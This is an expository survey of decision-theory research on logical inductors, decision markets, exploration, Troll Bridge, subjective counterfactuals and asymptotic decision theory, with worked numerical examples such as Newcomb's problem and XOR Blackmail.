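Research on how to pay experts for advice has led to a similar result. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts forecast the outcome of each option and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose. Bets on the options not chosen are void, like conditional contracts about an action the agent doesn't take.

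*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how this can tempt an expert to lie. A manager must hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 percent. If the expert honestly raises A's figure to 70, the manager still hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's figure below 70, the manager hires A, and the expert earns money for improving the forecast for A.

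Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honesty an expert's single best policy only if every option has some chance of being selected. Suppose the manager will certainly not hire B, and two experts disagree only about B. Nobody will ever find out how B would have done, so any given report has the same expected payment for both experts. Honesty would be strictly best for both only if each had a higher expected payment from their own honest report than from the other's, which is impossible because a report that is better for one expert is also better for the other.

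If every option has some chance of being chosen, the manager can give experts an incentive to forecast honestly by dividing each payment by the probability of the chosen option. For example, if the manager hires A with probability 0.05, a forecast about A earns 20 times the usual payment if A is hired, which averages to 0.05 × 20 = 1 times the usual payment. This average is the same for any nonzero probability, so an expert gains nothing by influencing the decision.

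However, the manager may have to make very large payments. The multiplier is 1,000 when the probability is 0.001, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also notes that small probabilities make the experts' rewards vary widely. In a logical inductor, the stakes don't grow this way. The wealthy trader loses the same 90 dollars per exploration however rarely the agent explores, so correction is slower when the agent explores less often.

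Chen and colleagues doubt that experts would believe a manager who promised to risk hiring the slower developer, since managers prefer faster ones. Garrabrant's agent has its exploration rule in its source code, so the same problem doesn't arise for its traders unless the agent can rewrite itself.

The theorem applies to markets in which experts revise a shared forecast one after another. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a zero-sum competition between two or more forecasters that needs no random choices. Under its optimistic decision rule, if the forecasters underrate the best action, one of them can win at the others' expense by reporting the action's true value, which ensures that the decision maker takes it. A small trader in Garrabrant's example may know what the 10 is worth, but it can't move the price far enough to make the agent take the 10, so it never gets the chance to win.

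### The dispute over futarchy

Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025), argued that voiding bets on the rejected options distorts prices even when nobody is trying to manipulate the market. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. The organizers will flip the coin whose shares cost more, pay 1 dollar a share for heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. A share in coin A is worth 60 cents, but a trader may pay more than that for a share in coin B, because the trader will get a refund if others discover that B always lands tails and its price falls, and will win if they discover that it always lands heads.

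Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), agrees that prices can be badly biased in such cases, but only if new information arrives after the traders bet and before the decision. In an experiment he recounts, Bolton Bailey ran a real market on the two coins and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. Traders first bid B far above A, but the closing prices were accurate. Hanson proposes deciding immediately after trading and letting people with inside information trade. If the decision time is uncertain, the organizers can hold a new market at each possible time, with waiting as a third option. He adds that prices conditional on random decisions also avoid the bias.

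Garrabrant's agent already follows the advice about timing, because it acts on the day's prices as soon as the inductor has set them. Its problem is closer to one that So8res mentioned in a comment on Dynomight's post. A malicious trader with enough money might be able to push the market towards a bad option and keep it there, because bets on the rejected option never settle. Occasional random decisions would help, because they would settle some of those bets. Deciding sooner wouldn't help, since the manipulator doesn't rely on new information.

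## Should the belief about taking an action differ from the belief conditional on taking it?

An exploring agent learns what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which can differ from what happens when it takes the action as a rule. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about a similar distinction. Causal decision theory tells an agent to take the action that would cause the best result. It treats as fixed anything the action can't influence, such as a prediction someone has already made. Evidential decision theory tells the agent to take the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. If taking an action would be evidence of something good, that counts in the action's favor, even if the action doesn't cause it.

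For an evidential agent, the counterfactual belief about an action simply is the conditional expectation. A causal agent allows the two to differ.

### Causal and evidential agents with an inductor

Abram Demski compared LICDT and LIEDT, versions of the two theories that use a logical inductor. Both agents explore in the same way. For each day n there is a sentence Sₙ that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below ε that day. If Sₙ is true, the agent explores by taking the action it least expects to take when exploring. The inductor can't predict exploration days much better than by giving each day a probability of ε. In the long run, an agent with k available actions takes each one on at least a fraction ε/k of days.

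On all other days, the agents choose as follows:

- LIEDT takes the action a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a).
- LICDT takes the action a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ).

LIEDT estimates what to expect if it takes the action, while LICDT estimates what to expect if it takes the action as an exploration. Like random assignment in a drug trial, exploration is meant to remove any link between the action and the world that isn't an effect of the action. Both agents add their observations to the deductive process.

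Demski tried each agent on a problem that its theory is supposed to handle well, and both failed. For evidential decision theory, this is Newcomb's problem, where the agent should leave the smaller sum. In Demski's version, the predictor uses the agent's own inductor. If the inductor gives probability p to the agent leaving the smaller sum, the agent gets 10p if it takes that sum and 10p − 1 if it leaves it. LIEDT learns these payoffs and so takes the sum, as Garrabrant's exploring agent does in a similar problem. The probability p then falls towards 0 and LIEDT earns almost nothing, whereas an agent that reliably left the sum would earn about 9.

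The problem for causal decision theory is XOR Blackmail. A disaster that causes the agent a loss of 2 happens on 1 percent of days. A blackmailer who can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter asking for a payment of 1, but only if either the disaster will happen or the agent will pay, and not both. Paying doesn't affect the disaster. But when LICDT receives a letter and explores, the disaster happens exactly when it refuses to pay. It learns to expect a loss of 1 from paying and 2 from refusing, so it pays.

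This policy is expensive. An agent that always pays gets a letter on the 99 percent of days without a disaster, so it loses an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 a day. An agent that always refuses gets a letter only when the disaster happens, and loses an average of 0.02 a day.

In a later comment, Demski noticed that Garrabrant's exploration rule, which makes the agent take any action it thinks too unlikely, stops it from paying, but for the terrible reason that it expects to pay. Suppose the disaster happens once in a million days and ε is 0.01. If the agent paid on even 1 percent of days, about 9,999 of every 10,000 letters would reach it on days when it pays. On receiving a letter, it would be more than 99 percent sure that it was about to pay, so the rule would make it refuse. The rule also harms the agent in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see whether the box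 is full. The predictor fills the box only if the agent would then leave the smaller sum, but if the agent became sure it would leave that sum, the rule would make it take the sum, so in the long run it sees only empty boxes.

### Agents that know their own policies

Demski attributes this to a ratifiability condition that both agents satisfy. A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. LIEDT and the predictor already know how likely LIEDT is to leave the smaller sum, so its choice on a given day gives it no further evidence about the prediction. The usual argument for leaving the sum, that doing so would be evidence of a full box, therefore does not apply, and LIEDT treats the contents of the box as fixed, much as a causal agent would.

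LICDT departs from causal decision theory in the opposite direction. If someone can foresee even LICDT's explorations, their behavior varies with them just as an effect would. LICDT therefore treats a perfect blackmailer's knowledge of the disaster as a result of its own payment. According to Demski, who didn't prove every case, both agents leave the smaller sum if the predictor is perfect and take it if the predictor is fallible. They also pay a perfect blackmailer and refuse a fallible one. He concludes that the textbook verdicts on the two theories rely on an unstated assumption about how an agent reasons about the logical link between its action and a prediction of that action.

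A related result holds for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that in Newcomb-like problems, agents that learn the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy. So this limitation does not depend on logical inductors.

If LIEDT settles on one action, it takes the others only when it explores, so it gives them the same value as LICDT does. The two agents can then disagree only about the value of the usual action, and only if its payoff depends on whether the agent took it while exploring. Demski sets such problems aside as unfair, because they could be designed to penalize any particular decision theory. He proved that the agents settle on the same action when the payoff depends only on the action taken, stays the same every day and is different for each action. The five-and-ten problem meets these conditions. He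 conjectured that the two agents can also settle on the same policies in a wider class of problems, where payoffs may depend on the inductor's probabilities for the actions as well. A problem can have several policies that the agents could settle on, so they could still end up with different ones in practice.

### The troll under the bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, the payoff does depend on why the agent acts. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The story is a retelling of *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where an action pays off only if arithmetic is consistent.

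```
U():
    if A() = stay, output 0
    if A() = cross and arithmetic is consistent, output 10
    if A() = cross and arithmetic is inconsistent, output −10

A():
    for u = 10, then 0, then −10:
        if arithmetic proves "A() = cross → U() = u", cross
        if arithmetic proves "A() = stay → U() = u", stay
```

This agent considers the best outcomes first, which protects it from harmful spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but it still refuses to cross the bridge. Let C be the sentence "if A() = cross then U() = −10".

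1. Suppose arithmetic proves C, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Arithmetic proves that staying yields 0, so the agent never gets as far as crossing for −10. It must have found a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. From this false premise, arithmetic also proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10". That is the first sentence the agent checks, and it crosses if the sentence is provable. Arithmetic can verify all this, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
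5. Arithmetic has now proved that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. It is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
6. So if C is provable, then C is true. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

If arithmetic is consistent, it doesn't prove that crossing has a better payoff, because such a proof would lead to a contradiction by step 3. The agent finds the proof that staying yields 0, so it stays. The proof in the original post applied Löb's theorem inside the supposition that the agent crosses, and a commenter objected that this isn't valid in general. The steps above avoid the objection by applying the theorem to the whole sentence C.

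The same commenter noticed that the argument seems to depend on what the agent does by default when its proof search finds nothing. The reply was that if the agent crosses by default, the troll can be changed to blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default.

*Troll Bridge* doesn't criticize this agent for staying. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong, because it should be unsure.

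### Agents that weigh risks

An agent that reasons with probabilities should be able to accept a small risk. If it assigns an explosion a probability of one in a million, crossing should be worth 10 × 0.999999 − 10 × 0.000001 = 9.99998. The second version of Troll Bridge shows that such an agent may still refuse to cross.

This agent gives probability 0 to everything that arithmetic refutes. It follows a chicken rule, crossing if its probability of crossing is 0 and staying if its probability of staying is 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, or stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

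Suppose arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Its conditional expectation for crossing, if it has one, is −10, which is worse than the 0 from staying. The agent must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the bridge explodes. Once again, the claim that crossing yields −10 is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem gives a proof of it. The agent becomes certain that crossing yields −10 and stays.

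The agent would refuse to cross for a gain of 10 even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001, because it gives the explosion a probability of 1.

Exploration doesn't solve this by letting the agent see that the bridge holds, because the troll in this version counts exploring as crossing without a good reason and blows up the bridge. *Troll Bridge* describes a strange result, without proving it, for an agent that uses a logical inductor. The agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then one day find the proof that crossing blows up the bridge and never cross again except to explore.

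Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2017) had outlined a proof for a similar agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent uses an inductor's prices from an early day to choose a policy, which then picks today's action. Staying yields 5, and crossing yields 10, or 0 if the agent crosses as an exploration. Suppose that by the early day the deductive process has proved that crossing yields 0. If the prices respect this proof, the agent chooses the policy of staying. It then crosses only when exploring, which does yield 0, so the argument by Löb's theorem works. Using prices from an earlier day only delays the result, as long as that day also moves forward over time.

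The proof needs prices to follow a new theorem closely enough to change the agent's choice. An ordinary inductor's prices do so only approximately, so Demski claims the result only for sufficiently late days. Paul Christiano doubted this step in a comment and suggested considering a trader that has 90 percent of the initial money and wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that such a trader loses its money immediately if prices jump to certainty as soon as something is proved. He expected an ordinary inductor to behave in much the same way, but admitted that its slower price changes might block the proof.

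The argument also requires an agent that reasons logically about itself. A simple reinforcement learner never looks for proofs, so whether it crosses depends on its initial expectations. If the troll punishes only exploration, a learner that initially expects to cross safely will keep doing so. A troll could also punish every crossing that past successes don't justify, but then no learner could ever have a first success. Because that problem would be impossible, failing it would not be evidence about the learner's reasoning.

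### A trader that keeps the agent crossing

Alex Appel's *Passing Troll Bridge* finds that the answer to Christiano's question depends on how the inductor limits its traders. Appel agrees that an inductor whose prices jump after each proof probably makes the agent stay. The original algorithm may also make it stay, because of a loophole in Budgeter.

Budgeter limits what a trader can lose in any plausible world. Once the deductive process has proved that crossing causes an explosion, no plausible world remains in which the agent crosses safely. A trader that bets on an explosion, using contracts that pay nothing if the agent stays, can then no longer lose money. Budgeter therefore lets it buy any number of these contracts, so even a trader with little money can place an order large enough to outweigh a richer trader's. A proof of the explosion would then lower the price enough to make the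 agent stay, as the argument by Löb's theorem requires.

The same loophole affects the five-and-ten problem. In Garrabrant's argument, a wealthy trader keeps the agent taking the 5 because no other trader has enough money to move the price. But if the deductive process proves "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10", a small trader can buy unlimited contracts on this outcome and overwhelm the wealthy one. Appel concludes that the argument for different inductors settling on different bills is invalid as it stands, but still strongly suspects that any given inductor could settle on either bill, depending on the order in which the deductive process finds its proofs.

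Appel's repair limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, based on its budget and past results. A rich trader, called the enforcer, can then keep the agent crossing. In this version, a safe crossing pays 1, an explosion pays 0 and staying pays 0.5. The enforcer starts to buy contracts on a safe crossing when their price falls below 51 cents, and will have spent all its money by the time the price falls to 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has money left, the expected payoff conditional on crossing stays above 0.5 and the agent crosses.

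The other traders can lower the price only by selling contracts to the enforcer for at most 51 cents. Each contract is worth a dollar after a safe crossing, so they lose at least 49 cents on it. They profit only when the agent crosses to explore and the bridge explodes. If this happened on 1 percent of crossings, the enforcer would gain an average of at least 0.99 − 0.51 = 0.48 dollars per contract. If the enforcer started with enough money, it would probably never run out.

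Appel didn't prove this last step, which needs a version of the gambler's ruin theorem for a player facing a much richer opponent. The theorem concerns players who keep making unfavorable bets. The argument also assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market faster than news of safe crossings.

The repaired market is no longer a logical inductor, because some efficient traders could exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on proven sentences. Appel claims that it keeps every property proved in "Logical Induction", because the traders in those proofs place only small bets, but still calls the repair a hack. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes the approach as interesting but unprincipled. Traders get free money when prices lag behind proofs, which is a reason to make prices follow proofs more closely, but doing so would make the agent's decision worse.

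### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* restated the agent's reasoning so that it sounds sensible. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The bridge would therefore explode, so the agent should not cross.

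Demski answers by comparing the agent to a chess player who could sacrifice a queen and force checkmate in four moves. The player thinks that only bad players give up their queen and that a bad player would bungle the next few moves, so the player expects the sacrifice to fail and rejects it. This reasoning is circular, since the winning move looks foolish only because the player rejects it. To judge a move, the player should first work out what it leads to, without assuming that only a fool would make it.

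The commenter pointed out that a player whose skill varies from day to day might reasonably avoid risky moves after making a few bad ones. Demski agreed, and conceded that an agent that acts only on proofs might also be reasoning sanely. He did not say the same of the agent that uses probabilities. That agent could cross as a calculated risk, and it has no independent reason to be certain of disaster.

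Someone else defended the agent's apparent belief that it can control whether arithmetic is consistent, arguing that if a program's source code implies that it won't do something and it does it anyway, then arithmetic really is inconsistent. Demski didn't find this absurd in itself, but he objected that the agent's only reason for expecting an explosion is, in a sense, that it expects one, and that thinking this way leads to poor results.

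A further comment distinguishes an observer's point of view from the agent's. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because only an agent with an inconsistent logic would do that. The agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause. On this view the agent's conditional belief is correct, but the agent shouldn't base its decision on it. The counterexample that inspired *Troll Bridge* came with a similar argument, that we should trust the intuition that the bad payoff isn't a real consequence of the action.

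Another proposal was that the agent should stop thinking before it finds the proof, or undo the thoughts that led to it. Demski replied that this assumes the agent can already tell which thoughts will harm it. An agent needs to think for a while before its beliefs are any good, and the proof is short enough that the agent may find it before then.

The agent also cannot simply drop the chicken rule. The troll exploits that rule, but without it the agent is vulnerable to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common.

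### Counterfactual beliefs that needn't follow proofs

Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, in a broad sense that covers any agent whose counterfactual beliefs aren't just conditional expectations. Demski resisted this conclusion for a long time because nobody could say what the correct counterfactual beliefs were. He came to accept that Eisenstat didn't need to specify them. Probability theory similarly requires the probabilities of rain and no rain tomorrow to add up to 1, but doesn't specify the probability of rain. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls the corresponding view the subjective theory of counterfactuals. It holds that many different counterfactual beliefs can be rational, and that the task is to find the few rules they must all obey.

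The main rule in the most permissive version is that if C(A | B) and B are both true, then A must be true, where C(A | B) means "if B were the case, A would be the case". The agent can therefore test a counterfactual belief about an action by taking the action. This version has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. The agent takes whichever action looks best, and tries something new only when it expects the information to make up for any expected loss.

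Such an agent can cross the bridge. The argument by Löb's theorem depends on the agent staying once it has a proof that crossing yields −10. But the rule doesn't make counterfactual beliefs follow proofs of if-then sentences, so the agent could have this proof, still believe that crossing would yield 10, and cross. The argument therefore fails, and if arithmetic is consistent, the agent gets 10.

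A commenter complained that this agent ignores conclusive evidence. Demski agreed that it must be willing to ignore the proof, and said that any solution needs something like this. He added that the agent would never see such a proof, because the proof doesn't exist if the agent would cross regardless. The agent can also learn its counterfactual belief by crossing many such bridges safely. The commenter suggested that the agent stop thinking in time, which Demski considered another way of keeping the proof from determining the agent's action.

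### The bookmaker's argument

Demski argues that a bookmaker can Dutch-book any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, meaning the agent will accept a set of bets that together guarantee it loses money. Eisenstat, who had favored allowing them to differ, eventually agreed.

The gap can cost the agent money, as in a version of Newcomb's problem where a small box contains $1 and a large box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the large box. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take only the large box or both, and believes that its choice can't change what is in them.

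| Action | Counterfactual expectation | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | $5 | $10 |
| Take both boxes | $6 | $1 |

A bookmaker offers to buy a contract from the agent for 20 cents. The contract pays a tenth of the agent's winnings if the agent takes both boxes, and the bookmaker gets a refund otherwise. Conditional on taking both boxes, the agent expects the contract to pay 10 cents, so it sells. When the agent chooses, the bookmaker adds a third option: take both boxes and buy the contract back for 50 cents. The agent now values the contract at 60 cents under its counterfactual belief, so it accepts. It still prefers taking both boxes to taking one, because it expects 6 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 5.70 dollars rather than 5. It ends up 30 cents worse off than if it had never traded, whatever the boxes contain. If it takes only the large box, the bookmaker gets the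 refund and loses nothing.

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the theory of learning agents, questioned this kind of argument in the comments. She asked why an agent should care that a bookmaker could exploit it if no bookmaker in its environment can make such trades. In her view, the standards for good beliefs should come from what helps an agent reach its goals. Demski accepted this as a weakness but defended Dutch-book arguments, saying that they lead to properties that seem desirable for other reasons.

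Demski also has an objection to the permissive version that doesn't involve a bookmaker, which is that its mistakes may never be corrected. Suppose the agent in the example takes only the large box and receives 10 dollars. Its belief about that action must now match the result. But it still thinks the contents were independent of its choice, so it concludes that taking both boxes would have given it 11 dollars. A trader who knows that taking both would have yielded 1 dollar can't profit from this. With a conditional contract, the trader would at least get its money back when the agent takes only the large box. But a bet on what would have happened stays open, and its price can remain near 11 dollars forever. He leaves open whether a cleverer trader could profit.

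Eisenstat once defended the agent's belief as reasonable. The agent might suspect that the predictor rewards it only for taking the large box as an experiment, and would give it nothing for doing so regularly. No experiment could refute this suspicion. But Demski wants an agent to learn the value of the bills in the five-and-ten problem by trying them, and a rule that lets the agent keep such suspicions could prevent this.

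### Equal in practice but not by definition

Demski proposes that the counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in every situation the agent actually faces, but that the agent shouldn't compute one from the other. Suppose an agent at the bridge has counterfactual expectations of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and its conditional expectations are the same. No bookmaker can exploit it. The argument by Löb's theorem supposes that arithmetic proves crossing yields −10. Under that supposition, the conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but the counterfactual one could remain at 10, and the agent would cross. The argument therefore fails, no such proof exists, and the conditional expectation never falls, so the two expectations differ only in a situation that never arises.

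The troll could blow up the bridge for any agent whose counterfactual expectation differs from its conditional one. Demski answers that such a troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide by conditional expectations. Agents that do decide that way don't cross, so no agent could cross safely, and not crossing would be the right choice.

The remaining problem is making the two expectations agree in practice. Demski wants rules that bring them together as the agent learns, without requiring them to be equal at all times. One idea is a basic conditional contract, which traders buy directly instead of assembling it from ordinary shares, and which returns their money if its condition is false. A proof that crossing causes an explosion must affect the price of an assembled contract, but it might not affect the price of a basic one as long as real crossings never end that way. This approach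 would give up the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio. Demski hadn't constructed such a contract when he wrote the post, and he described his view as settled only if the mathematics works out.

A person could also correct the agent by telling it when one of its counterfactual expectations looks badly wrong. This feedback would have to be sparse, since nobody wants to review every alternative to every decision.

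An agent that wasn't designed to follow proofs could still learn something like logic. If it learned patterns that work much like arithmetic, a troll could target an inconsistency in those patterns instead. Demski agreed with a commenter that this is a serious concern for counterfactual beliefs that an agent learns from experience.

Kosoy asked a related question about infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent's hypotheses may describe only part of its environment. She wanted a concrete case where an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it doesn't respect logic. Demski had none, and said he wasn't claiming that it would fail. By respecting logic he meant giving probability 1 to what is provable, or 0 to what is refutable, at least when the proof is short enough to find. He couldn't construct an interesting Troll Bridge problem that an agent without this property would fail.

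He thought it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents and other learners would cross the bridge, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them from crossing. But that wouldn't explain how an agent that does respect logic should reason about the bridge. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian form of modal logic, and said she didn't yet know what would come of it.

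## Can counterfactual beliefs be defined so that spurious ones are excluded?

The subjective theory of counterfactuals lets an agent hold almost any belief about an action it hasn't taken, so it doesn't rule out a falsely low value for taking the 10. Other proposals require the belief to come from a particular source, such as the inductor's beliefs on an earlier day, a function that anyone can compute, or the lengths of proofs. In another approach, the agent doesn't have to imagine its own program producing an output that it doesn't produce.

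### Beliefs from an earlier day

An agent that is nearly sure it will take the 5 assigns almost no probability to taking the 10, so it has little to condition on. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* proposes taking beliefs about untaken actions from some day k when the agent's inductor still gave each action a reasonable probability, long before day n.

The post applies this to Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. The agent takes action 1 or action 2, and its payoff in dollars is

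Uₙ = 1,000,000 × Pₙ₋₁(Aₙ = 1), plus 1,000 if Aₙ = 2.

An agent that reliably takes action 1 earns about 1,000,000. An agent that explores at unpredictable times ends up taking action 2 and earning about 1,000, for the same reason that Garrabrant's exploring agent gets 11 instead of 104.

The proposed agent therefore explores predictably. The prices on day k determine whether it will explore on day n, and with which action. The inductor can't predict this on day k, but it has time to compute it by day n − 1. When the agent explores with action 2, the predictor expects it, so the agent gets only 1,000. If the agent is nearly sure on day n that it won't take an action, it values that action at the payoff the inductor expected on day k, conditional on exploring with that action. It then values action 2 at 1,000 and action 1 at 1,000,000, so it takes action 1.

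The post doesn't discuss the five-and-ten problem, but the design should work on that problem much as ordinary exploration does, and it carries the same risk of disastrous experiments.

Another drawback is that the day-k beliefs leave out everything the inductor has learned since. Suppose action 2 pays an extra 1,000,000 if some sentence X is true, and the inductor gives X a probability of one half until day n. The agent should take action 2 exactly when X is true. If it does, the predictor gives action 1 a probability of one half, so when X is false, action 1 is worth 500,000 and exploring with action 2 would yield only 1,000. But the day-k beliefs still give X a probability of one half, so they value action 2 at 1,000 + 500,000 = 501,000, and the agent wrongly takes action 2 when X is false.

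To correct this, the agent combines old beliefs about what its action leads to with new beliefs about everything else. It uses a variable Y that summarizes what the inductor has learned:

belief in φ if the agent takes a = sum over y of Pₖ(φ | Aₙ = a and Y = y) × Pₙ(Y = y)

Each probability is also conditional on the agent exploring. In the example, Y can be X. When X is false, the estimate for action 2 falls to 1,000 and the agent correctly takes action 1.

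Y must be independent of the action according to the day-k beliefs, because otherwise learning Y would bring back information about which action the agent takes. This requirement resembles differential privacy, the study of how to publish useful statistics without revealing much about any one person. Here Y should reveal as much as possible about X and nothing about the action.

If X is correlated with the action, the post builds Y by adding randomness. For example, suppose that on day k, X has an 80 percent chance of being true if the agent explores with action 1 and 60 percent if it explores with action 2. The method gives Y three possible values:

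| Value of Y | Probability under either action | X under action 1 | X under action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | false | false |
| b | 0.2 | true | false |
| c | 0.6 | true | true |

Y has the same probability distribution under both actions, so learning its value reveals nothing about the action. Y and the action together determine X.

The post states a theorem for payoffs that depend on the action, on coin-like sentences such as X, and on earlier predictions of the action. For each such problem, there is a logical inductor with which the agent does at least as well as the best agent that always takes the same action, apart from an error that shrinks to 0. The proof sketch adds a wealthy trader that bets the agent will take the best action. The agent's estimates then lead it to take that action, so the trader is right. This trader is like Garrabrant's wealthy trader, but with a helpful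 belief. The argument shows only that a good inductor exists, and someone must still give the agent a suitable k and Y.

The author later wrote that the article has major flaws. The method chooses Y to reveal as much as possible about X to someone who already knows the action, but the theorem and examples work only if Y alone reveals as much as possible about X. For example, suppose X is a fair coin toss unrelated to the action, and exploration picks either action with equal probability. Let Y equal X under action 1 and the opposite of X under action 2. Y reveals nothing about the action, and together with the action it determines X, so it gets a perfect score on the original measure. But an agent that holds Y fixed while imagining the other action must also imagine that X changes, although its choice has no effect on X. Y alone reveals nothing about X, so it gets the lowest possible score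 on the corrected measure.

The author also conceded that the theorem depends heavily on the choice of X, and that including enough sentences in it isn't sufficient.

A later design, meant as a replacement, assumes that the agent's observation encodes a signal telling it whether to explore and a hidden state of the world, in a way the agent doesn't know. To consider another action, the agent keeps the hidden state and changes the signal, using whichever decoding gives it the highest expected utility in advance. Given a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, this agent provably earns as much as possible, apart from its forced explorations. The proof covers only problems where the payoff depends only on the action and the hidden state. That excludes Troll Bridge, where the payoff depends on why the agent crosses. An extended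 version of the agent would still refuse to cross.

### Functions that anyone can compute

A function's output for the input 10 doesn't depend on which bill the agent takes. If the function returns 10, the deductive process can eventually prove it, and a trader that bet on 0 loses its money even if the agent always takes the 5.

A 2021 proposal uses this idea to block the spurious proof. It rewrites the universe program as a function of the agent program. To evaluate taking the 10, the agent looks for proofs about what the universe returns for a copy of the agent altered to take the 10. The altered copy does take the 10, so a spurious proof has no false premise to start from. Arithmetic proves that the payoff is 10 and, if it is consistent, can't also prove that the payoff is 0, so the agent takes the 10. But this method doesn't account for what others infer from the agent's code. Suppose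 the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program that cooperates only if its cooperation is what makes the other player cooperate. Each altered copy has a fixed move, so the opponent defects against it, and the agent concludes that it should defect too.

This proposal also assumes that the agent already knows how its payoff depends on its program. Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is for agents that don't know. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, from 2018, gives the agent a finite list of possible functions, called embedders, each of which takes a strategy as input and returns a payoff, possibly at random. On each day, the agent does the following:

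1. For each embedder, it asks the inductor what payoff the embedder would return for the agent itself, and compares this with the payoff the inductor actually expects. It rejects the embedder if the difference exceeds a tolerance that shrinks towards 0. The write-up calls this the reality filter.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the strategy with the highest expected payoff.
3. It picks the embedder that promises the most and follows that embedder's best strategy.

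Suppose the agent has these three embedders for the five-and-ten problem:

| Embedder | Payoff for the 5 | Payoff for the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $5 | $10 |
| Pessimistic | $5 | $0 |
| Optimistic | $20 | $10 |

With only the first two embedders, both predict the agent's payoff correctly while it takes the 5, so both pass the filter. The accurate embedder predicts a best payoff of 10 dollars and the pessimistic one only 5, so the agent follows the accurate one and takes the 10. The pessimistic embedder then wrongly predicts 0 dollars, and the filter rejects it. The false belief about the 10 does no harm because the agent follows the embedder that predicts the highest payoff among those that pass the filter.

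The optimistic embedder is right about the payoff of the 10 but overestimates the payoff of the 5 by 15 dollars. If the agent takes the 5 with probability p, the embedder therefore overestimates the agent's expected payoff by 15p dollars. The filter rejects the embedder when this error is clearly above the tolerance, and the agent takes the 10. When the error is clearly below the tolerance, the agent follows the embedder and takes the 5. As with Garrabrant's exploration rule, p settles near the threshold, which here is the value at which 15p equals the tolerance. If the tolerance is 15 cents, the agent takes the 5 on about 1 percent of days, and this share goes to 0 as the tolerance shrinks. ADT has no separate exploration rule, but in this example the agent still tries an action that a surviving embedder overrates.

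This optimism can cause endless harm if the list of embedders is infinite. Suppose pressing a button always gives the agent an electric shock. One embedder predicts a single shock followed by a reward on every later press, another predicts two shocks and then rewards, and so on. However many shocks the agent has had, some embedder still predicts a reward for the next press, so the agent never stops pressing. One suggestion is to penalize more complex embedders.

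ADT does well on Agent Simulates Predictor if it learns to use the true embedder. That embedder applies the strategy "always take action 1" to both the agent's choice and the prediction, so it predicts a payoff of 1,000,000. The write-up also reports about 90 percent confidence that ADT refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks for money if it lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor rewards only agents that would have paid. ADT fails at this problem because it chooses each action separately and so doesn't pay.

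Researchers set ADT aside for some time because two ADT agents seemed to crash into each other in the game of chicken. In this game, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes an embedder called the Spoofer, in which the other driver believes it is facing whatever strategy the agent tries out. If the agent tries "always go straight", the imagined opponent swerves. Going straight therefore appears to win under the Spoofer, so two ADT agents that both rely on it go straight and crash.

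The 2018 write-up replies that the filter would reject the Spoofer after enough crashes, since the Spoofer would keep predicting that the opponent swerves. A commenter who had helped invent ADT disagreed, describing a version in which the embedder takes the whole agent as input, not just its action. This embedder correctly predicts a crash for ADT itself and passes the filter, but it still predicts a win for a simple program that never swerves. The original paper excluded such embedders by requiring similar payoffs for agents that act alike. Whether ADT crashes may therefore depend on whether we keep that condition.

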